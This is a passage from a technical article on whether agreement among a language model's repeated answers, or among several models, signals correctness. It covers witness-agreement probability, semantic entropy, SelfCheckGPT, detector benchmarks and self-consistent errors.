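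Kirsch and Gal found that in a group of 25 image classifiers, calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on pictures like those in training, and was worse still on pictures from another source. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an estimate of the error rate matters most. The error rate still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, so the pattern is real even though calibration doesn't fully explain it.

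A later method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy on new data using right answers only for familiar data. Across many networks, accuracy on the new data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the familiar data. Agreement between pairs of networks, which can be measured without right answers, tends to follow the same line. However, *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that even in a simple theoretical model, the lines for disagreement and error can have the same slope but different heights.

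*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, after further training for a specific task. Versions of one model that differed only in the order or choice of this extra training data agreed too often on new data, which made them look more accurate than they were. Giving each version different random starting weights in its final layer largely solved the problem. On one question-answering test, the average error of the estimates was 6% of the true score, compared with 10% when only the order of the data varied and 16% when each version saw a different subset. Users of commercial chatbots can't retrain them this way, and two chatbots they pick may share far more errors than the method allows.

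### Agreeing witnesses

In a 1946 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the philosopher C. I. Lewis considers unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". There are many false stories a witness could tell, so independent witnesses would rarely choose the same one.

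Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Suppose each witness independently names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is 30%. It rises to 62% if two witnesses name Smith, 86% if three do and 96% if four do, although each witness is wrong most of the time.

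Lewis also held that agreement can't make reports credible if none of them has any credibility on its own. *Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) treats this as a separate thesis from the claim that agreement raises probability. Laurence BonJour rejected it in 1985, arguing that enough independent agreement would point to the truth even among habitual liars. Later proofs by Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson support Lewis, given the usual definition of independence. Each report multiplies the odds of guilt by the chance that the witness would name Smith if Smith were guilty, divided by the chance if Smith were innocent. For a witness who guesses, the two chances are equal, so the report leaves the odds unchanged. Even if twenty such witnesses all named Smith, the probability of guilt would still be 10%.

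That result seems wrong at first, since twenty matching accusations hardly look like chance. Roche discusses the explanation that people tend to imagine witnesses who are as likely to tell the truth as to lie. With ten suspects, such a witness names the culprit half the time, while a guesser does so only a tenth of the time. These witnesses therefore already have the credibility that BonJour thought unnecessary.

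Whether agreement between models supports an answer depends on how accurate the models are. On four-option questions, two models that guess independently are each right 25% of the time, and no more often when they agree. If both do worse than guessing, their agreement is evidence against the answer. For example, two independent models that are right 10% of the time and choose at random among the three wrong options are right on only 4% of the questions where they agree. Models can do worse than guessing on questions about popular misconceptions.

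Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that reports that fit together better are not always more likely to be true, whatever measure of fit is used, even if the witnesses are independent and have some credibility. The likelihood also depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

Multiple-choice questions show how this can happen. Suppose two models each know the answer half the time and otherwise guess among all the options. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time with ten options and 89% with three. If they know the answer only 10% of the time, they are right less often with ten options (33%) than with three (47%) when they agree. Agreement is always stronger evidence with ten options, but each option starts with a probability of one in ten instead of one in three, and agreement between models that know very little is too weak to make up the difference.

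### When independence fails

Lewis holds that agreement has no value if the witnesses arranged it. If it did, unreliable reporters could help establish the truth just by agreeing on a story. The argument therefore needs independent witnesses, and Olsson (2002) explains what this means in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* Once we know whether Smith is guilty, learning what one witness said must not change what we expect another to say. If three of the four witnesses in the earlier example had merely copied the first, the probability of Smith's guilt would be 30% instead of 96%.

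Partial dependence weakens the evidence without destroying it, as Olsson notes, but even a little copying can do considerable damage. Suppose the second of two witnesses copies the first with some probability and otherwise answers independently:

| Chance that the second witness copies the first | Probability that an agreed accusation is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 34% |
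| 100% | 30% |

Independent witnesses rarely agree on a wrong name, so copying makes agreement between witnesses much weaker evidence. A 10% chance of copying more than doubles how often they agree on a wrong name. The same risk applies to questions with many possible answers, where agreement would otherwise be the strongest evidence.

Chatbots don't normally see each other's answers, but they can still make the same error because they share a source. Two models may have learned it from the same training text or found it on the same web page. The Condorcet jury theorem, a classic argument for majority voting, assumes that votes are independent, so shared sources weaken the case for trusting an answer because most chatbots give it.

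Repeated answers from one model are much less independent than answers from different models, because they come from the same learned probabilities. Ten matching answers from one model are evidence of truth only to the extent that the answers it assigns high probability are usually right.

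## Detecting hallucination by asking one model repeatedly

Asking one model the same question repeatedly can expose an error only if the model spreads its probability over several answers when it lacks the right one. There are good reasons to expect this spread for facts that rarely appear in the training text.

### Why missing knowledge scatters answers

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token in a large collection of text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the training software adjusts the model to make these penalties smaller.

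Suppose a model has to predict, as a single token, the birthday of someone it has no information about. If it gives all 365 dates the same probability, the training penalty is ln 365, or about 5.9, whatever the correct date is. If it puts 90% on one arbitrary date and divides the rest equally, the penalty averages about 8.2, because that date is almost always wrong. Training therefore pushes the model to spread its probability over all the plausible dates. If asked for the birthday ten times, a model that gives every date the same probability would give ten different dates 88% of the time. Real models favour some dates over others, but one that was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday still gave three different dates.

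Kalai and colleagues prove that errors on such facts are hard to avoid. Their proof links writing statements to the easier task of sorting statements into valid and false ones. A language model can do this sorting if we accept as valid only the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at sorting. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the model missorts about half of an even mix of the two, so nearly all the birthdays it states are false.

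For arbitrary facts of this kind, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning comes from a statistical estimate I. J. Good published in 1953. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, has roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be from a species not yet on the list. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, we can expect many others to be missing from it.

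Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they lack a fact because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. A model that is guessing gives a specific answer each time it is asked the same question, but often a different one.

This argument does not cover falsehoods that the training text repeats. Later stages of training can also concentrate probability on fewer answers without adding knowledge.

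### Voting over one model's samples

The simplest use of repeated answers is to choose the most common one. Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many solutions, and kept the final answer that occurred most often, whatever reasoning led to it. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

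Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most probable one but doesn't come up every time. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six wrong answers 10% of the time each. A vote over 40 samples will almost always be right. If one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time instead, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. When Mistral-7B-Instruct named 22 authors for *The Kill List*, a vote would have chosen Barry Lancet.

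Voting across repeated samples selects an answer without indicating whether it may be wrong, but the rate at which the samples agree can be used to detect hallucination. This works well for numbers and multiple-choice options, while free text requires a way to decide which answers match.

### Checking each sentence with SelfCheckGPT

A paragraph can mix true and false sentences, so a single score for the whole text is of limited use. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, scores sentences separately:

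1. The model writes the response that the user wants to check.
2. The same prompt goes to the model again several times, at a temperature high enough for the responses to vary.
3. A comparison program scores each sentence of the original against each new response, from 0 if the response supports it to 1 if the response contradicts it.
4. The sentence's final score is the average over all the new responses.

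Suppose a biography gives someone's birthplace. If 14 of 20 new biographies clearly contradict it and the other six support it, the sentence scores 0.7. The comparison program is often a *natural language inference* (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. Simpler versions count words. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) includes one that treats a response as suspect if its words are rare in the new samples. This method is fast but could miss an error made of common words.

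### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further the next year. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those that imply each other and computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting answers equally. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

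If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the three terms are 0.6 × 0.51, 0.3 × 1.20 and 0.1 × 2.30, and their sum, H, is 0.90 nats. If all ten answers match, p is 1, its logarithm is 0 and H is 0.

| Sizes of the groups | Agreement rate | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

The two middle rows have the same agreement rate, but semantic entropy is higher when the remaining answers are more scattered.

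If the question has only one right answer and the grouping is correct, the 6, 3, 1 split means that at least four of the ten answers are wrong. The right answer could be in any of the groups or in none of them. To turn the 0.90 score into a probability of error, someone would have to check how often the model was wrong on similar questions with similar scores.

Ten matching answers prove even less. They are only rough evidence that the model rarely gives any other answer, since a model that gave a different answer a quarter of the time would still produce ten matches in a row about 6% of the time. Even an answer the model always gives may be a self-consistent error like "Caerleon".

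### The early experiments

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. SelfCheckGPT used an NLI model to compare the sentences in each biography with 20 new samples. Its area under the precision-recall curve for finding false sentences was 0.93, compared with 0.73 for random ordering. This measure depends on how common errors are, so these figures are not comparable with an AUROC.

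Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using questions from five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (reading comprehension), BioASQ (biomedicine), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (maths word problems). Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

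The paper's abstract limits the method to confabulations, "a subset of hallucinations". But the AUROC counted every wrong answer, including those the model repeated, which semantic entropy was not designed to detect.

In 2024, OpenAI tested the link between frequency and accuracy more directly with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked each model every question 100 times and checked whether the answers it gave more often were more likely to be right. This was true of every model they tested. For o1-preview, the best calibrated model, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so answers it gave about 80% of the time were right about 80% of the time. Frequency therefore helped predict accuracy even on questions chosen to be difficult, but only on average, and some frequent answers were still wrong.

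### Benchmarks in 2026

The early papers used different models, questions and numbers of samples, so their results are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from recent open models, with five samples per question for the methods that need them. The table gives average AUROCs over eight question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
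|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Classifier on internal states (SAPLMA) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

*Perplexity* measures how improbable the model found the tokens of its own answer, and it requires no extra samples. It outperformed every sampling method in the benchmark, including semantic entropy, on all four models, though only barely on the smallest. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use because it had outperformed such token-level measures in the original tests.

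Part of the decline may come from the set-up, because Li and colleagues used only five samples, included multiple-choice questions, and had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers. But a separate experiment supports one of their figures. They measured 0.72 for semantic entropy with Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, and *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.70 for the same model and dataset.

The benchmark may also make weak detectors look better than they are. Li and colleagues used the test results to choose the direction of each detector's score, and none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. A detector that ranked right answers as slightly more suspect than wrong ones would therefore appear slightly better than guessing.

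The type of question affects scores at least as much as the choice of detector. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT with NLI scored between 0.83 and 0.92 across the four models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it scored about 0.66 for all four. Semantic entropy fell from between 0.71 and 0.79 on TriviaQA to between 0.54 and 0.60 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA test was small, with 154 questions for one of the models, but the drop fits the theory that models give varying answers when they lack the information but repeat popular falsehoods consistently.

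In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) found the same problem in four very small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Over 600 answers, a self-consistency score had an AUROC of 0.64. Semantic entropy as designed had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and reached 0.53 only after Cherif reversed its scores. Cherif attributes this to the models' tendency to settle on one misconception when wrong but phrase right answers in varied ways, which the grouping step evidently counted as different meanings.

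Cherif also sorted the answers into eight equal groups by self-consistency. In the least consistent group, 73% of answers were wrong, compared with 36% in the most consistent. More consistent answers were therefore more likely to be right, but a user could not safely rely on even the most consistent ones. Some of the difference between the groups probably reflects which dataset a question came from, because the datasets varied widely in difficulty, with error rates from 2.5% to 93%.

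Results for larger commercial models are no better. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) took ten samples per question from GPT-5.4 on six text datasets, and semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. Across the models and datasets the paper studied, many questions with wrong answers produced only one meaning group, so their semantic entropy was zero. The share of such questions ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

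### Errors in grouping

Answers in the same meaning group can still differ. Pawar and colleagues used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough. They did not test whether the answers implied each other. The lists can be almost identical for two amounts of money that differ in one digit.

In their test on handwritten cheques with GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. A variant called *Von Neumann entropy*, which uses the degree of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups, scored 0.77 on the same samples. On the financial summaries, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.75. This suggests that the grouping step had discarded useful differences between the answers. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, however, the variant scored only 0.58 on cheques and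 0.47 on summaries, so it isn't a reliable fix.

Grouping can also separate answers that belong together. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different. Some questions also have several right answers. One of Pawar and colleagues' ambiguous questions is about the number of jurors in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number varies by place. A model that gives all four has high semantic entropy even though every answer is correct.

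### Too few samples

A small sample can miss answers that the model sometimes gives. If a model gives something other than its usual answer 10% of the time, the chance that all samples match is 59% with five samples, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Semantic entropy calculated from a few samples therefore tends to be too low.

One correction estimates how many groups there would be with unlimited samples. If N samples form K groups and n₁ of those groups contain only one answer, the estimate is KN/(N − n₁). For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3 groups. As in the birdwatcher's estimate, groups seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. But when all ten answers match, n₁ is 0 and the estimate stays at one group, so the correction changes nothing in the case where semantic entropy most needs correcting. In the tests on GPT-5.4, corrections of this kind usually changed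 the AUROC by 0.01 or less.

Raising the temperature doesn't reliably help either. Pawar and colleagues tried several temperatures with a detector that combines semantic and token signals. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.63 at temperature 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.2. On the ambiguous questions it fell from 0.70 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

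### Long answers

Two paragraphs rarely imply each other, because each usually contains a detail the other leaves out. If the method compares whole paragraphs, nearly every sample forms its own group, and semantic entropy is high whether or not the answer is true.

Farquhar and colleagues checked long answers by breaking them into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question several times. The claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions. The scores show which claims are suspect, but checking a biography with 20 claims takes 300 answers if each claim gets three questions and each question is answered five times.

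Comparing long answers directly seems to work badly. On maths problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning, Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.62 for semantic entropy and 0.69 to 0.82 for simple word overlap between the same five samples. Semantic entropy probably did worse because its grouping step did not distinguish different routes to the same result from different results.

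### Languages with less training text

Models make more errors in languages that are rare in their training text. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested whether detectors also do worse in those languages, using four models and questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When asked for the seat of Irion County in Texas, the largest model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

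On questions like this one, the models' average accuracy was about two thirds lower in Bengali and Urdu than in English. The detectors' performance, measured by AUROC, fell much less. The drop in accuracy from English to Hindi, Bengali or Urdu was roughly four to five times the drop in AUROC for semantic entropy, and five to seven times the drop for SelfCheckGPT.

These ratios may overstate how well the detectors hold up, because accuracy can fall almost to zero, while a detector that is only moderately good in English can't fall far before its AUROC reaches 0.5, which is no better than chance. Detectors that use the models' internal states did better than both sampling methods in every language. But when Datta and colleagues trained one of those detectors on English alone, its AUROC on the county questions was about a quarter to a third lower in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English. Sampling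 methods need no such training, although the program that groups the answers has to work in the language being tested.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and comparing them adds to that. When Li and colleagues timed hallucination detectors on a 3-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy with five extra samples took 444 seconds per 100 questions, and perplexity took 4.5 seconds.

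*Semantic entropy probes*, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, need only one answer to each new question once they are trained. To train a probe, the developer computes semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of questions and records the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe, a simple classifier, then learns to predict from those numbers whether semantic entropy will be high or low.

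In Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, the probes scored 0.81 on Llama 3.1 8B, where semantic entropy scored 0.62. They also did better on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama 3.2 3B. The probes can outperform the measure they imitate because five samples give a noisy estimate for any single question, and a classifier trained on many questions can average out some of the noise.

Training directly on answers marked right or wrong worked at least as well on all four models, as the SAPLMA row in the table shows, but the probes can be trained without an answer key. Both methods require access to the model's internal states, which companies do not give to users of their chatbots.

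Another way to save computing is to have the model assess whether it can solve a problem before it answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to decide whether to attempt a maths problem or pass it to a stronger system. Its decisions scored 0.80 on macro F1, which weights both kinds of decision equally. Self-consistency with five full answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy scored 0.75. The trained model used about 151 tokens per decision. However, a problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right, so a decision to attempt it does not guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

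### Adding information from inside each answer

When all the samples match, further evidence has to come from something other than their meaning. Ma and colleagues use *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to tokens before they are converted into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. Two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 4 and 2. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information is useful because high logits suggest that the training data included plenty of similar text.

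The Semantic Energy method samples and groups answers as before. It then averages the logits of the tokens in each answer, adds up these averages within each group, divides by the total number of samples and reverses the sign. A higher result means more uncertainty. On two models and two question sets, one Chinese and one English, it raised the AUROC from 0.70–0.77 to 0.75–0.81. On questions where all the samples had the same meaning, Semantic Energy scored 0.59–0.67, while semantic entropy can only score 0.50.

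That is a real improvement, but detection is still weak. The pretraining penalty depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't directly set the overall level of the logits. The link between logits and knowledge is an experimental finding and may not hold for every model. Most users of commercial chatbots also can't see logits.

Some companies let developers see the probabilities of the chosen tokens, and Pawar and colleagues built detectors that need only these and the sampled text. Their *TopK* score adds the average uncertainty over individual tokens to the variance between samples in the probability the model assigned to its own answer. On reading-comprehension questions with GPT-5.4, *TopK* scored 0.75 and semantic entropy scored 0.48. The service revealed only one candidate for each token, so the average uncertainty was always zero and the *TopK* score came entirely from the variance.

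They also trained a classifier, *Stacked*, on both token and meaning signals. It was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. Standard semantic entropy and its close variants led in only one. With at most 200 questions per dataset, many of these differences could be due to chance. Stacked also needs examples from the same kind of task, already marked right or wrong.

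Token signals can fail on the same questions as semantic entropy. Among wrong answers whose samples all had the same meaning, 21% to 56%, depending on the dataset, had a lower TopK score than the typical right answer, which means the model had given their tokens high probability.

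## Wrong answers that a model repeats

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, repeating the question won't reveal the error. Tan and colleagues studied these self-consistent errors, counting an error only if all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 matched the greedy answer.

This definition requires all 15 samples to match, but a low temperature makes matches more likely because it favours the most probable answer. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the wrong one 80% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it gives the wrong answer 94% of the time, and all 15 samples are wrong in 40% of trials. Some of the errors that the study counted as repeated would probably have varied at temperature 1.

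Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of all errors. These need not be the same errors in every model, because a larger model may learn the right answer to some questions that a smaller one always gets wrong, while repeating a wrong answer to others that the smaller one answers inconsistently.

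### Detecting repeated errors

To test detectors, Tan and colleagues built two sets of answers for each model and dataset. One combined right answers with self-consistent errors only, and the other combined right answers with the same number of inconsistent errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
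| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and both datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. We should expect a score near or below 0.5 on self-consistent errors. If every such error has zero entropy, it ties with the right answers that never vary and ranks below those that do. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers with zero entropy and can't exceed 0.5. The few scores slightly above 0.5 suggest that the entropy of these errors was not always zero.

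The classifier on internal states did much better, but it also lost ground on self-consistent errors, so these errors resemble right answers even inside the model. Tan and colleagues therefore added a second model as a verifier. The verifier processes the question and the first model's answer without writing anything, and another classifier learns to predict from its internal states whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines the two classifiers:

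score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

The researchers chose the weight λ that worked best on separate validation data. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the first model's states alone gave an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a verifier with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.84 or 0.85, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, which means the first model's states added nothing. In principle, an open model could therefore check answers from a commercial chatbot whose internal states are hidden, if someone has enough labeled answers to train the classifier.

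The method works because different models seldom repeat the same error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time. Llama is also five times larger, so it should get more of these questions right.

### High agreement on hard questions

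*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement predicts correctness on harder questions. These came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a US mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For an assignment, 53 students in a graduate computer science course each collected 50 answers per question at temperature 1. They used GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, and collected 265,000 answers in all.

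Ding calculated the rank correlation between a question's agreement rate and whether its most common answer was right, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was positive for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. AIME had the higher values, from 0.31 to 0.59. These are the GPQA results:

| Model | Mean agreement rate | Most common answer right | Correlation | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
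|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models but no more accurate than mini. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. The other rates in the table imply an error rate of about 65% when agreement was lower, so high agreement was only a modest sign of accuracy. For mini without written reasoning, the same calculation gives error rates of 36% with high agreement and about 68% with lower agreement, so agreement was a much more useful sign of accuracy.

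The errors also recurred when different people asked. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's answers showed at least 80% agreement and at most 30% accuracy for everyone who tested it. Ding notes that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which makes these figures somewhat worse than they should be.

The course members wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact versions of the models. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with fixed versions and a single prompt on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than mini's did, 89% against 82%, and both models were right on 48% of the questions. The difference between the models in how well agreement predicted correctness was too small to be reliable with so few questions.

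Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Stopping once the early answers agreed cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate of the majority answer. Using agreement to decide which questions to pass to a larger model didn't work. On GPQA, this approach reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for always using mini, because the hard questions went to a model that was more consistent but no better at answering them.

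### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice test, a model may repeat a letter partly because of the option's position in the list. To test this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, and collected 50 answers to each with the options in the original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and mini's on only 35%. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was there, compared with 25% for an even split.

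Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after the options were shuffled, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Avoiding D doesn't explain these drops, because D was originally correct for a quarter of the questions and should be correct about as often after shuffling. With only 48 questions, the drops may be partly due to chance. The changes in the content of the models' answers are stronger evidence that choosing the same letter fifty times can overstate how firmly a model favours the answer itself. Shuffling the options between samples would remove this source of agreement, which open-ended questions don't have.

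### Newer models and models that reason

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind the best models now. Ding found a similar pattern in an exploratory test of three newer models that reason internally before they answer, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Each model answered 48 GPQA questions ten times. Opus reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 36% of those. The corresponding error rates were 20% for Sonnet and 43% for Haiku.

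Opus was therefore the most consistent of the three but not the most accurate. It answered 58% of the questions correctly against Sonnet's 63%, a difference of only about two questions. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet, but with so few questions the uncertainty ranges overlap. Ding could not set the temperature, so these agreement rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's.

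When GPT-4.1 and one of the Claude models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option between 50% and 71% of the time. Ding expected between 27% and 38%, based on how often each model picked each letter when wrong. The 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found is consistent with this because it includes questions that the second model got right. Ding's percentages come from only 12 to 15 questions for each pair of models, and the result for Opus could be chance.

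In the larger test on financial questions, most wrong answers by GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also consistent, so repeated errors still seem common in newer models.

Models that write out long reasoning can also repeat a wrong answer within a single attempt. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted small reasoning models every 64 tokens and asked for their current answer. Some systems save computing this way by stopping a model once its latest answers agree. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the right one, 46.

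Mo and colleagues had the same model work through 500 mathematics problems three times each, and interrupted it to ask for its current answer. The first answer it repeated at three consecutive interruptions was right 50.5% of the time, while its final answers were right 90.7% of the time. They also asked for the current answer in two different wordings at the same point. The two wordings got different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 16% in the final third. Many early answers were therefore placeholders that the model gave because it had to answer.

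Each interruption comes later in the same reasoning, so matches between these answers are much weaker evidence than matches between separate attempts. The experiment shows that a model can drop a wrong answer after giving it many times, but it doesn't measure how often a reasoning model repeats an error across separate attempts.

### How much agreement to expect on a wrong answer

If a model prefers a wrong answer, independent samples will agree on it. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 70% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time and other answers 10% of the time. In a set of 50 samples, about 35 will match on the wrong answer even though no sample affects another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers such preferences explain. They started with Ding's data:

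1. They selected the sets of 50 answers in which the most common answer was wrong and calculated the average agreement rate.
2. For each question, they estimated the model's preferences from the other sets of answers to that question, leaving out the set under test.
3. They simulated new sets by drawing 50 independent answers according to those preferences, and kept the simulated sets in which the most common answer was wrong.
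4. They divided the average agreement rate in the simulated sets by the rate in the real ones.

A ratio of 100% means that preferences alone account for all the agreement. For the GPT-4.1 models, the ratio was 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. A simpler simulation, which spread the wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question.

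The researchers then collected their own samples from five newer open models in the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 series, using one fixed procedure with four sets of 32 answers per question. The ratio was between 100% and 106% for every model on both benchmarks. Further simulations showed that the excess over 100% comes from estimating the preferences from only a few sets of answers.

Different prompts may explain the gap for GPT-4.1. Ding's data came from many people who each used their own prompts, so preferences estimated from the answers one person got may not fit the answers another got. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let preferences vary between sets of answers, their simulation more than accounted for the AIME gap. They also compared pairs of answer sets from GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA question. Even when at least 98% of the answers in one set agreed, the other set had a different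 most common answer 17% of the time. That would almost never happen if both sets came from the same probabilities.

But the GPT-4.1 models and the open models differ in both family and sampling procedure, so the data can't show which difference causes the gap. The open models' results suggest that, for a fixed model and prompt, the model's preference for a wrong answer is enough to explain why its samples agree on it. Collecting more samples measures that preference more precisely but doesn't show whether the answer is true. The method also doesn't show where the preference came from.

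### Repeated errors on facts the model can recall

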